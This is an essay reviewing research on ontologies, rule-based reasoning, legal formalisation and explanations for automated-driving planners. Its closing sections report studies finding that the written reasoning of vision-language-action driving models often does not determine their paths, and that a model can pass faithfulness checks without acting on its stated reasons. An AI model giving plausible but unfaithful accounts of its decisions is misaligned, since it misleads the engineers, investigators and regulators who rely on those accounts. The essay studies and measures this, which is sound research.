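*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system that uses a reasoner to advise a neural planner. The system converts detected objects into facts, and the reasoner applies rules to derive which road user poses a risk to which other. It derives a risk only when the facts for that scene satisfy every condition of a rule. The system then translates the risks into text and adds them to the input of a vision-language model, whose internal state steers the planner. Compared with a version that supplied rules because they were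 relevant to the scene, this raised the overall planning score by 1.30 points and the score for avoiding collisions by 2.76. The advice seems to help, but the proof extends only to the text and doesn't constrain the planner.

A veto preserves the most, and it is roughly what Horrocks proposes with his supervisory layer. Its designers have to choose how it treats missing facts. If the layer blocks only plans it can prove unlawful, a missing fact lets a bad plan through. If it blocks every plan it can't prove lawful, it keeps the guarantee in the table but may leave the car stationary whenever the camera's output is uncertain. The car also needs a safe fallback for when the layer blocks every plan. Engineers have to verify that fallback too, because stopping isn't always safe, for instance on a level crossing.

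### Finding dangerous situations in recorded traffic

The most detailed work on uses before deployment is by Westhofen and colleagues, who set out in 2022 to recognise "criticality phenomena", factors associated with a higher risk of an accident, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. They wrote A.U.T.O. in OWL as 26 connected files covering subjects such as roads, roadside structures, moving objects and weather. They formalised 16 phenomena from a catalogue of roughly 300 described in plain language. One concerns a cyclist who rides from the pavement onto a pedestrian crossing as if entitled to priority, which German law grants only to cyclists who dismount. The rule has to follow the same cyclist through two successive moments and check that a driver is approaching on an intersecting path.

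The method was tested on drone recordings of four intersections in Aachen, with 16 scenarios lasting three minutes in all and 361 road users. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian who appears from behind parked vehicles. The reasoner correctly found that the two had been hidden from each other and that their relative speed was high. It also applied the rule for strong braking correctly, but the car's deceleration was just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s², so it didn't report what a human observer would have called hard braking.

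Across the 16 scenarios, the reasoner found 114,922 phenomena, or 628 per sampled moment. Most were hidden pieces of road infrastructure, such as lane markings under a car. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that such high counts raise doubts about how precise the definitions are. They also looked for a link between blocked views and crossing paths. Of the eight pairs of cars and pedestrians on crossing paths, seven had also been hidden from each other, compared with 61% of the other pairs, but eight pairs are far too few to rule out chance. The researchers also treated the drone data as correct, so their results don't show how the method would cope with a car's own imperfect sensors.

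In 2022 the researchers reported no run times, only that the reasoner needed a great deal of time and memory. In their 2024 paper, they timed four queries over 20 seconds of simulated traffic, sampled ten times a second, on a fast desktop computer. The quickest run took 25.54 seconds, and some hadn't finished after ten hours.

Much of that time went on conclusions of the form "A or B". If the ontology says that every human is a driver or a pedestrian, a reasoner may be able to prove that someone is one or the other, but not which. Testing the two possibilities separately would miss that conclusion, and testing them jointly is slow. Westhofen, Jung and Neider, in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*, found a way to rewrite queries so that they need fewer joint tests. Their method was about 19 times as fast on average, though the gain varied enormously. The table shows the largest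 simulated scenes of each kind that both methods finished.

| Query | T-junction, 2024 method | T-junction, rewriting | Crossroads, 2024 method | Crossroads, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths crossing those of pedestrians or cyclists | 626 s | 17 s | 457 s | 24 s |
| Passing parked vehicles | 2,938 s | 133 s | 351 s | 1.5 s |
| Turning right | 1,420 s | 904 s | 2,209 s | 1,500 s |
| Changing lanes without signalling | 13,409 s | 4,971 s | 31,733 s | 7,207 s |

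A few of these times are now close to the 20 seconds of traffic they cover (the 1.5 seconds is for a crossroads without any parked vehicles), but checking an hour of driving for unsignalled lane changes at the crossroads rate would take 15 days on one machine. The times exclude loading the data. The queries also search a finished recording, in which the program can look ahead to later moments, so the method is a tool for analysing drives afterwards. Researchers who wanted to run ontology reasoning in a moving car have used much smaller ontologies. Westhofen and colleagues mention an entrant in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, that used one to interpret the layout of roads.

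### Generating tests and watching for violations

Once engineers have formalised a situation, they can search recordings for examples of it, or check whether a simulated run contained the situation it was meant to test. They can also generate scenes from the ontology, discarding combinations it rules out. This is useful, but researchers had done little of it by 2022. The survey by Luettin and colleagues lists three works on test generation, three on risk assessment (A.U.T.O. among them) and only one on verification, which is weak support for a proposal that relies so heavily on verifiability.

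Newer work mostly uses scene graphs and temporal logic instead of OWL. *STADA* (2026) generates tests from requirements in a logic with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", applied to a sequence of scene graphs. With G for "always", a simplified school-bus requirement would be

G (busFlashing → ¬passing).

A formula can require that, at every moment, if a school bus ahead is flashing its lights, the car is not passing it. A drive without any school buses satisfies this formula trivially, so a thousand such drives would be no evidence that the car obeys it. A test generator can use the formula to aim for scenes in which a school bus ahead is flashing its lights.

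Engineers can use the same formulas to monitor a car while it drives. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) explain in *The SGSM framework* that this is difficult because engineers state driving rules in terms of vehicles and pedestrians, but the car receives images and lidar point clouds. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* presents a framework that extracts a scene graph from the sensor data, evaluates simple propositions on it, and combines them over time into rules. The framework has monitored three leading systems from a competition in the driving simulator CARLA. According to Liu and colleagues, related systems include SGSM++, which turns temporal safety rules into runtime monitors, and a monitor by Toledo and others that uses a vision-language model to extract the spatial relations.

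A monitor of this kind treats the scene graph as complete. If the graph contains no stop sign, the monitor treats the proposition that a stop sign controls the car's lane as false and records a lawful drive through the junction. This is a particular problem when the monitor and the planner share the same perception system, because any sign the planner misses is also missing from the monitor's graph. The monitor's record would be much better evidence if it drew on a separate detector or a map of stop signs.

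Speed can be a problem even without a formal ontology. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes that engineers draw each requirement as a pattern of objects and relations. A monitor then compares the pattern with the current scene graph and returns true or false. The comparison method isn't yet suitable for use while the car is driving.

### Has the planner been trained for this?

A graph can also describe the data a neural planner has learned from, which would help engineers judge where to trust it. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) converted driving data from Singapore and Boston into about 250,000 small graphs, one for every half-second. Each records the lanes, crossings and road users near the car. The graphs have node types and named relations but no formal ontology or reasoner. Database queries look for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following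 another vehicle, and the combination found determines the type of scene.

A score then estimates the planner's competence in a scene s:

Competence(s) = Coverage(s) × (1 − Complexity(s))

Coverage is the number of training scenes of the same type, divided by a chosen target n and capped at 1. Complexity is the average of three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: how many kinds of things are present, how many obstacles there are, and how demanding the surrounding traffic is. If n is 2,000, a type of scene that occurs 500 times in the training data has a coverage of 0.25. If its complexity is 0.2, its competence score is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

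Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. If the competence score worked well, the planner's errors would fall steeply as the score rose. The score's correlations with the four measures of error were negative, as expected, and statistically significant, but they ranged only from −0.087 to −0.103. A correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in error. The rate of large misses was higher at middle scores than at the lowest ones. In one low-scoring scene, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay put behind a stationary vehicle.

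The graphs omit a lot that might explain the errors. They contain no traffic lights, stop lines or signs, so a red light and a green one look the same. The queries found no pattern in 1,618 Boston scenes and 5,457 Singapore scenes, including one that appears to be in a car park. Braat and colleagues expect that more patterns and a record of how scenes change over time would improve the score. They didn't compare the score with established methods that estimate a network's uncertainty from the network itself.

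Even so, the counts are useful whether or not the competence score predicts anything. In the Singapore data, the car is on a roundabout in only 287 of 179,144 half-second scenes, and an engineer can respond by collecting more data on roundabouts.

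## Can traffic law be written as rules a car can apply?

Traffic law is the strongest candidate for explicit knowledge in a car because legislators have already written it as rules, but they wrote most of it for people. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2022) distinguish technical regulations for manufacturers from laws for drivers in *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*. Engineers can translate a regulation on braking devices into a formal language fairly easily because it is detailed and needs little interpretation. But an automated car has to obey the laws for drivers, including the duty of "due care and attention", which is deliberately flexible and takes knowledge of both the physical and the social world to apply.

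Some of those laws don't obviously fit a car without a driver. Under Rule 161 of the UK Highway Code, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively, which may be pointless for a car with rear-facing sensors. Drivers must also make sure that children in the car wear seat belts, and McLachlan and colleagues ask who, if anyone, inherits that duty when nobody is driving. That is a choice for legislators that better logic can't settle.

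### The distance rule, step by step

German law requires drivers "generally" to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop if it suddenly brakes. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule as its worked example.

Lawyers first define the terms. "Distance" could mean a gap in space or in time, and the legal reading is space. "Large enough" depends on the stopping distance, which depends in turn on speed, reaction time, tyres, weather and road surface. Engineers then need a formula. A simple one, for two vehicles travelling at the same speed v, is

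d ≥ vρ + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b)

where d is the gap, ρ the reaction time, a the deceleration of the car behind and b that of the vehicle ahead, with a no greater than b. The first two terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the third gives the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking.

At 108 km/h, or 30 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and both vehicles braking at 8 m/s², a car needs a gap of 30 metres to the vehicle ahead. If worn tyres limit its braking to 6 m/s², it needs 49 metres. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that one research group worked with legal experts to choose its threshold from court interpretations and standard formulas such as this one. A computer that reacts in half a second would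 need only 15 metres if both vehicles braked equally. A reasoner would apply whatever number the engineers entered, but a court would have to decide whether a 15-metre gap was lawful.

That leaves the word "generally". The rule has exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, and nobody can list them all. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect that drivers have certainly obeyed it and one to detect that somebody has certainly broken it:

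Obeyed: for all vehicles f and g, preceding(f, g) ∧ generally₁(f, g) → enoughDistance(f, g)

Broken: for some vehicles f and g, preceding(f, g) ∧ generally₂(f, g) ∧ ¬enoughDistance(f, g)

In the partial definitions, generally₁ covers every pair of vehicles outside a convoy, and generally₂ covers only those pairs that are also moving faster than 10 m/s. Suppose two cars that are not in a convoy pull away from a traffic jam at 5 m/s, three metres apart, and that this gap is too short. The formula using generally₁ is false because the gap is too short, so the program can't certify the driving as lawful. The formula using generally₂ is also false, because the cars are too slow, so the program can't report a violation. A person has to judge the case. This is a sensible way to treat a vague term, but it leaves some of the law outside the program.

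### Exceptions and conflicts

When legislators do list an exception, engineers can write it as a separate rule. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for rule 171 of the Highway Code, which requires drivers to stop before crossing the line at a junction with both a stop sign and a solid white line. Their version applies unless "there is an exception for the vehicle", and a second rule grants an exception to emergency vehicles. Engineers can add more exceptions later without changing the original rule. The method relies on the closed-world assumption, because the program has to treat an exception as absent whenever it can't derive one.

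Defeasible deontic logic treats exceptions more directly. "Deontic" means that it deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a conclusion. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, apply it to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Under rule 140 a driver must not overtake without a clear view of approaching traffic and the ability to overtake safely. In simplified notation, with [F] for forbidden and [P] for permitted, this becomes:

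r₁: ⇒ [F] overtake

r₂: clearView, canSafelyOvertake ⇒ [P] overtake

r₂ ≫ r₁

Rule r₁ has no conditions, so it always applies. On an open road, r₂ also applies and contradicts r₁. The last line gives r₂ priority, so the driver may overtake. If a bend hides the road ahead, only r₁ applies. Without the priority, neither conclusion would follow on the open road.

Priorities between rules are easy to get wrong, even on paper. In another example, Bhuiyan and colleagues use one rule that forbids vehicles to pass traffic along the edge of the road and another that allows motorcycles to do so. They give the second rule priority but then conclude that the vehicle may not pass, which is the opposite of what the priority implies.

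Rules can also conflict when neither is an exception to the other. Suppose a second rule forbids hard braking without good reason, and another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 108 km/h. Under the half-speedometer threshold, the automated car is immediately breaking the distance rule. It can brake hard and break the second rule, or slow gently by 3 m/s and keep breaking the distance rule for about ten seconds.

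Manas and colleagues' survey describes one remedy, a "rulebook" that ranks rules by importance. If the ban on hard braking ranks above the distance rule, the car slows down gently. Avoiding a collision ranks above both, so the car brakes hard if the vehicle ahead then brakes sharply. The ranking is a moral and legal judgement as much as a technical one. The original rulebook proposal ranks ethical duties, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above local customs, such as taking turns where lanes merge.

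### Which logic suits which part of the law?

The cut-in also shows why time matters. Engineers might decide that a car has ten seconds to restore the gap after somebody cuts in. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), they could write

G (cutIn → F≤10 s enoughDistance).

Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a car is from compliance. If the required gap is 54 metres and the actual gap is 48, the rule has a value of −6 metres at that moment, so a planner can tell a small breach from a large one.

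| Approach | What it expresses well | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology with rules | Kinds of road, vehicle and marking, and how they relate | Facts that change, and exceptions that cancel a conclusion |
| Temporal logic | Order, deadlines and, in some versions, the size of a breach | Priorities between rules, which standard versions lack |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions, exceptions and priorities | Distances and durations, which other software must calculate |
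| Controlled natural language | Rules in restricted English that lawyers can read and check | Anything that the logic underneath can't express |

The distance rule needs something from several rows of the table. Westhofen and colleagues used an ontology to define basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and wrote the rules in a separate language with operators for time. A knowledge graph is well suited to defining the terms but needs to be combined with another formalism to express the rules, so the case for writing traffic law as explicit rules is broader than the case for knowledge graphs.

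### How much of the law has anyone formalised?

Westhofen and colleagues report the most detailed figures. Working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company, they identified more than 160 German traffic rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111. Most of the rest were definitions, which they handled elsewhere. Only 62% of the 111 formalisations, about 69, were complete. The others depended on terms the team could define only partly or not at all.

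A few difficult terms caused most of this trouble. The rules needed more than 600 terms. The team assumed the car could perceive about half of them, and had to define the rest. It could not fully define fewer than 60 of those, about half of which were vague legal concepts. Better engineering might make it possible to complete some of the other definitions, but a vague legal concept stays vague until a court or legislator narrows it. The team tested 26 rules in simulation, but does not report how often its programs' results matched a lawyer's verdict.

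That missing figure matters because of what Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem. Congruence requires that a word such as "vehicle" cover exactly the same things for a lawyer as it does in the car's software. A lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while a machine-learning engineer may have trained the detector only on vehicles with wheels on the road. The car may then follow a tram too closely without its rule checker detecting a violation. The requirements engineers, programmers and testers involved in turning the law into software may each understand the word slightly differently too. The researchers aim for a system that accepts a manoeuvre as lawful only when a legal expert would accept it too, which is a weaker requirement than the perfect agreement they don't expect to reach.

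To compare their program with people, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed 40 overtaking manoeuvres, some clearly legal or illegal and others close to the limit, and asked drivers and domain experts to judge them. Participants agreed with the program's result about 85% of the time in the clear cases and 59% of the time in the borderline ones, which is not much better than chance. The researchers reasonably take the low figure as a sign that these cases were borderline, but it also means that a precise threshold gives a definite answer where people disagree. Neither figure measures legal accuracy because, as the researchers point out, only a court can interpret the law authoritatively.

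Nobody seems close to formalising a whole traffic code. Manas and colleagues find that most research covers only part of a code, such as the rules for motorway driving or basic traffic signals. They call encoding and maintaining even one country's full code "daunting". Every change in the law may require new rules, and a car that crosses a border needs a different set.

### Can language models do the translation?

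Language models could reduce this labour. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. It translated 15 correctly when the prompt led it through four stages, including a description of the traffic scene. It translated 12 correctly when the prompt gave worked examples instead of the four stages, and 11 when the prompt gave worked examples and the rules had already been rewritten in restricted English.

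The errors would matter on the road. In one translation of a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the "or" became "and". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The four-stage method also failed on two rules that the restricted-English version translated correctly, including one with a limit of three metres. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But GPT-4.1 also left "safe distance" as a name without a number. The law doesn't give a number, so a stronger model could only propose one for people to accept or reject.

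*Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, by Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner (2026), comes closest to building a knowledge graph automatically. A language model writes an OWL ontology from Highway Code rules. Software checks the syntax, then queries the structure, for example to confirm that no vehicle can be both compliant and in violation. When a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

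These checks can pass an ontology that misstates the law. Rule 172 requires drivers to give way when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines across the road, and mentions that the approach may also have a Give Way sign. In the ontology generated by Google's Gemini, the lines trigger the duty. The one generated by Mistral's model requires both the lines and the sign, so it imposes no duty where there are only lines. For rule 171, the ontology turns "wait for a safe gap" into a true-or-false property, so another component must decide which gaps are safe. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their checks mainly cover syntax and structure, and they don't report how often the ontologies get the legal meaning wrong.

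People make similar mistakes. Rule 170 tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. Sartor and Wyner's version omits the condition about turning, so a car going straight through a junction would have to give way to anybody waiting to cross. An engineer could spot and correct this error more easily than an equivalent one in a network's weights, because the rule is written in readable English.

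A car also has to work out which rules apply to the scene. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and matched each to a taxonomy of 227 road features, signs, weather conditions and other circumstances. A small language model without extra training found 96% of the correct matches, but about four in five of the matches it proposed were wrong. The researchers then trained a short list of numbers for each entry in the taxonomy and added these lists to the model's input. The model still found 95% of the correct matches, and the share of its proposed matches that were wrong fell to about one in four.

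Written definitions scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false matches, compared with 0.80 for the trained numbers and 0.30 for the unaided model. Using readable definitions instead of trained numbers therefore lowered the score only slightly in this experiment, although the definitions made the input about 17 times as long. Even the best version makes too many errors for a car to rely on it without human review.

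### A product that checks driving against the law

Ignite, a software company set up by the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella, wants to sell this kind of translation to carmakers. In May 2026, it and Oxford Semantic Technologies announced a product that uses the RDFox reasoner to compare simulated driving with machine-readable traffic law. In Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Felix Kortmann, Ignite's chief technology officer, promises "deterministic evidence" of lawful behaviour for European type approval, the certification a vehicle model needs before sale. He also expects manufacturers to spend less time coding rules by hand for each market.

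The project builds on FORVIA HELLA's "Traffic Rules Engine", which the company first showed as a concept in January 2024 and described in a July 2025 press release. The engine was meant to check a moving car's planned manoeuvres against the country's law and alert the car's control system to any breach. The company planned to install it in a car by the end of 2025 and have the testing firm TÜV Rheinland validate it on a test track, starting with motorway driving. TÜV Rheinland had also helped to develop the engine, so the validation would not have been fully independent.

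Ignite is still promoting the idea. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with a simulation company to combine their products, according to MarkLines' *Ignite by FORVIA HELLA and 51Sim partner to advance regulatory simulation validation*. The speaker list of Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo (2026), a trade fair, says Ignite's engine meets regulatory requirements that end-to-end AI alone cannot satisfy, but this is a sales argument. In the abstract of a June talk, *Explainable Compliance in AD*, Kortmann (2026) lists legal interpretation, conflicting constraints and differences between countries as challenges. By November, the abstract of *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* said that ambiguity would be "handled systematically" and conflicts "resolved deterministically".

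Neither an evaluation of the product nor the outcome of the planned track test appears to have been published. A useful evaluation would show how many provisions the rule set covers, how many of those it covers completely, and how often independent lawyers agree with its verdicts. "Deterministic" means only that the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict. If an engineer has chosen the wrong threshold for a safe distance, the program will make the same error every time.

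### When the car should break the rule

Critics of rule-based driving can fairly object that good drivers sometimes do what the rules forbid. Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry unloading furniture, with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. A human driver would probably wait a while, check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, whereas a car that follows the letter of the law may wait an hour.

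Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, took this very situation and wrote a rule for it. In plain words:

IF car a has stopped behind car b, a solid line separates their lane from the next, crossing it is illegal, the next lane is clear, and a is "Nervous", THEN a moves into the next lane.

"Nervous" means the car has waited long enough. If the car is "Relaxed", it stays where it is. The reasoner handled this scene and a similar one in 389 milliseconds on an ordinary computer of the time. This is evidence that the idea works on two small examples written by hand.

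The ontology does not handle the hard parts. OWL could not express the condition that no vehicle is in the next lane, so the researchers assumed that another program would keep a list of clear lanes. A separate program would have to decide when the car becomes "Nervous", and the researchers left the question of how long it should wait to psychologists. In the second scene, the car gets past a stopped vehicle by driving on the pavement. The paper defines a clear lane as one without vehicles, which would not protect a pedestrian.

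Researchers have since tried to distinguish justified breaches from ordinary ones. One framework that Manas and colleagues describe adds layers of exceptions to a basic rule, so that a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The system then records that the crossing was permissible. But "caution" is also vague and, like "safe distance", needs a threshold.

Sartor and Wyner go further and let the car offer its own justification for breaking a rule. A separate program, acting as police officer or judge, then accepts or rejects that justification. In their prototype, a car may also break a rule if it has enough penalty points left to cover the offence. This is a poor standard for a manufacturer, even if some human drivers may follow it, because the manufacturer would be deciding in advance to break the law across a whole fleet.

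A network trained on human driving may learn to cross solid lines without anybody having decided when it should. With explicit rules, engineers write the exception down, so before any car uses it, lawyers and regulators can debate the waiting time and the required view of oncoming traffic. But written exceptions cover only the situations that somebody has thought of. In any other situation, the rules give the car no lawful way past the obstacle, and it stays where it is until a person or another part of the system intervenes.

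## Can a knowledge graph explain a driving decision better than the network can?

People want explanations of a car's decisions for different purposes. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an apparently empty road and a van hits it from behind. An engineer needs to know which component caused the braking to repair it. An accident investigator has to reconstruct the event from whatever the car recorded and judge whether the car would still have braked if some detail had been different. A regulator cares less about this stop than about whether the car will do the same in every similar situation. The passenger wants to know whether something is wrong. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel to take over if necessary, wants to predict what the car will do next time.

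Only the passenger might be content with a reassuring but false explanation. The others would act on it, and might repair the wrong component or watch for the wrong hazard.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it states what caused the decision. "Slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing" is plausible whenever there is a pedestrian at a crossing. To find out whether it is faithful, an experimenter has to change the camera images or the sentence and see whether the car drives differently. If the car still slows after the experimenter erases the pedestrian from the images, the pedestrian wasn't needed for the decision. If the path stays the same when the experimenter rewrites only the sentence, the sentence didn't influence the path.

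Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition. In simplified form, let o be what the sensors report, z the decision that the model writes down, and a the path it then produces. The model is "mechanistically faithful" if, whenever an experimenter overwrites z with some other decision z′,

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′).

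The term do(z = z′) stands for replacing the written decision z with z′. The equation requires the sensors to affect the path only through the written decision, so if the experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right whatever the cameras show. This is too strict for a short sentence such as "nudge right", which doesn't give the width of the gap, so the path has to take such details from the images. A fairer requirement is that the path should change in the way the new words describe.

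Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing out a description of the scene may help a network plan even if the description omits the factors that determined the plan, so a better driving score is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Heat maps and named concepts

A heat map is a common way to explain an image network's output, such as a score s for braking. A program computes how much a tiny change in each pixel value xᵢ would alter s, and colours the image by the size of ∂s/∂xᵢ. Engineers can do this with almost any network without retraining it.

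The map shows where the influential pixels are, and people have to supply the reason themselves. If a school bus lights up on the map, an engineer may conclude that the network has learned to stop for flashing lights, but a network that braked for any large yellow vehicle could produce much the same picture. A heat map can also miss a cause entirely. Suppose that the braking score is

s = min(1, L + A),

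where L is 1 when the network detects the bus's flashing lights and A is 1 when it detects the extended stop arm. Either is enough for full braking. When both are present, a tiny reduction in L or A leaves s at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank over the two things that made the car brake. Other versions compare the image with a blank or blurred one to avoid this failure, but their results depend on which comparison the engineer chooses.

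A concept bottleneck changes the network itself so that it scores the scene on named concepts and then decides from those scores. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published such a system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*. They replaced the last layer of an existing neural planner with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that makes the driving decision from the concept scores. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that they trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. Driving performance changed by less than 1%, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the Motional engineers.

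In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers had taken it away. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. That explanation was false about the road and correct about the planner, which is what an engineer needs. In another test the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concept scores showed that it wasn't, and a separate emergency system turned out to be doing the braking. (The two accounts differ on the details. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner made no use of this.)

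These cases are good evidence that engineers can get useful explanations from a learned planner without a knowledge graph. But the guarantee covers only the step from concepts to decision, so it doesn't explain why the network mistook an empty road for a stopped vehicle. The last layer also works with scores, which can carry information that their labels don't describe. For example, a score of 0.83 instead of 0.80 for "close to cyclist" could encode something else, such as the width of the road, if that reduced errors in training. Motional also used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps", so the tests don't show how often the concepts would expose a fault in a more mature one.

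### Does written reasoning steer the car?

Vision-language-action models offer explanations in ordinary sentences. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take camera images and the car's recent motion as input and write what the company calls a Chain of Causation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A second network, the action expert, then produces the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lists human-readable reasons as an advantage of this design and reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning and action 37% more consistent. The company's marketing goes further in *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), which promises better safety auditing and more trust. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* contrasts the newest version, which has 34 billion parameters, with a black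 box that only outputs a steering angle.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert reads the first network's stored internal values for the whole sequence, including the images and the motion history as well as the written reasoning. The action expert could therefore produce the path from the images without using the written reasoning. Several groups have tested how much the written reasoning matters in models of this type.

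Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 50,000 recorded scenes to write its reasoning and then a path. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue, its planning score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. A version without cameras or reasoning scored 92.92. The models were relying on text that gave the car's speed, recent positions and route. Without this text, a version with cameras and reasoning scored only 54.56.

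The researchers then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a car that had drifted left appeared to have drifted right. In every output they inspected, the reasoning was still correct for the scene, but the path went the other way.

The mirrored test is the more persuasive of the two. The 92.39 doesn't prove that the words had no effect, because a planning score can stay the same while the path changes. And if a model without cameras can do so well on a benchmark, few of its scenes can have needed much reasoning. The study's attention figures are also a reason to be cautious about heat maps. A further-trained version of the model gave 19% of its final-layer attention to its own reasoning while writing its path, which looks like a substantial influence, but swapping the decision in the original version made almost no difference to the score.

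Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the path itself. They edited a model's own reasoning and had the model produce a new path from the same images and random seed. Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average shifts in the path, in metres. The last column counts the scenes in which the path ended on the side named in the model's unedited reasoning.

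| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its written reasoning, but deleting that text changes the path far more than reversing the decision stated in it. The images and route instructions probably produce both the reasoning and the path, so the two can agree without one causing the other. An auditor who checked only for agreement would rate AutoVLA well. The 37% gain in consistency that NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo-R1 may likewise not show that the reasoning determines the driving, because the training rewarded consistency.

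Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to a changed decision. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the shift is only 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras, but that is a harsh comparison. The end of the path moved 2.1 metres more than it did for a paraphrase, and a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" shouldn't move a car much further than that. The result in the first column is more damaging, because deleting the reasoning moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. A false sentence can therefore change the path, but removing the true one seems to make little difference, so it is doubtful that the true one explains the path.

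The Alpamayo models look worst in the last column, where their results are close to chance. The measure may explain some of this, because on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it started. On another set of scenes, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart. This suggests real turns, which are much easier to score.

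Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images. When they removed the object that a model had given as its reason, the reasoning no longer mentioned it, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and the model drove almost the same path.

Two other results are weaker evidence. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was causing the car's behaviour in a scene, and compared the accuracy of their answers with the accuracy of their paths. The correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, but with only 13 models the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong link remains possible. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and saw no change in its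 path, but they tested only one scene. The 349 scenes used by Manalu and colleagues provide better evidence.

Training might strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasoning and the path it chooses. Foutter and colleagues, whose team includes an NVIDIA researcher, first had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often became more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path carries out the stated justification. A planner rewarded for passing these checks scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one rewarded only for agreement between words and action, and 18% higher than one rewarded for accurate paths. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare events edited into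 the images. However, Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check without computing its path from the stated reasoning.

### Copying the reasons of a rule-based planner

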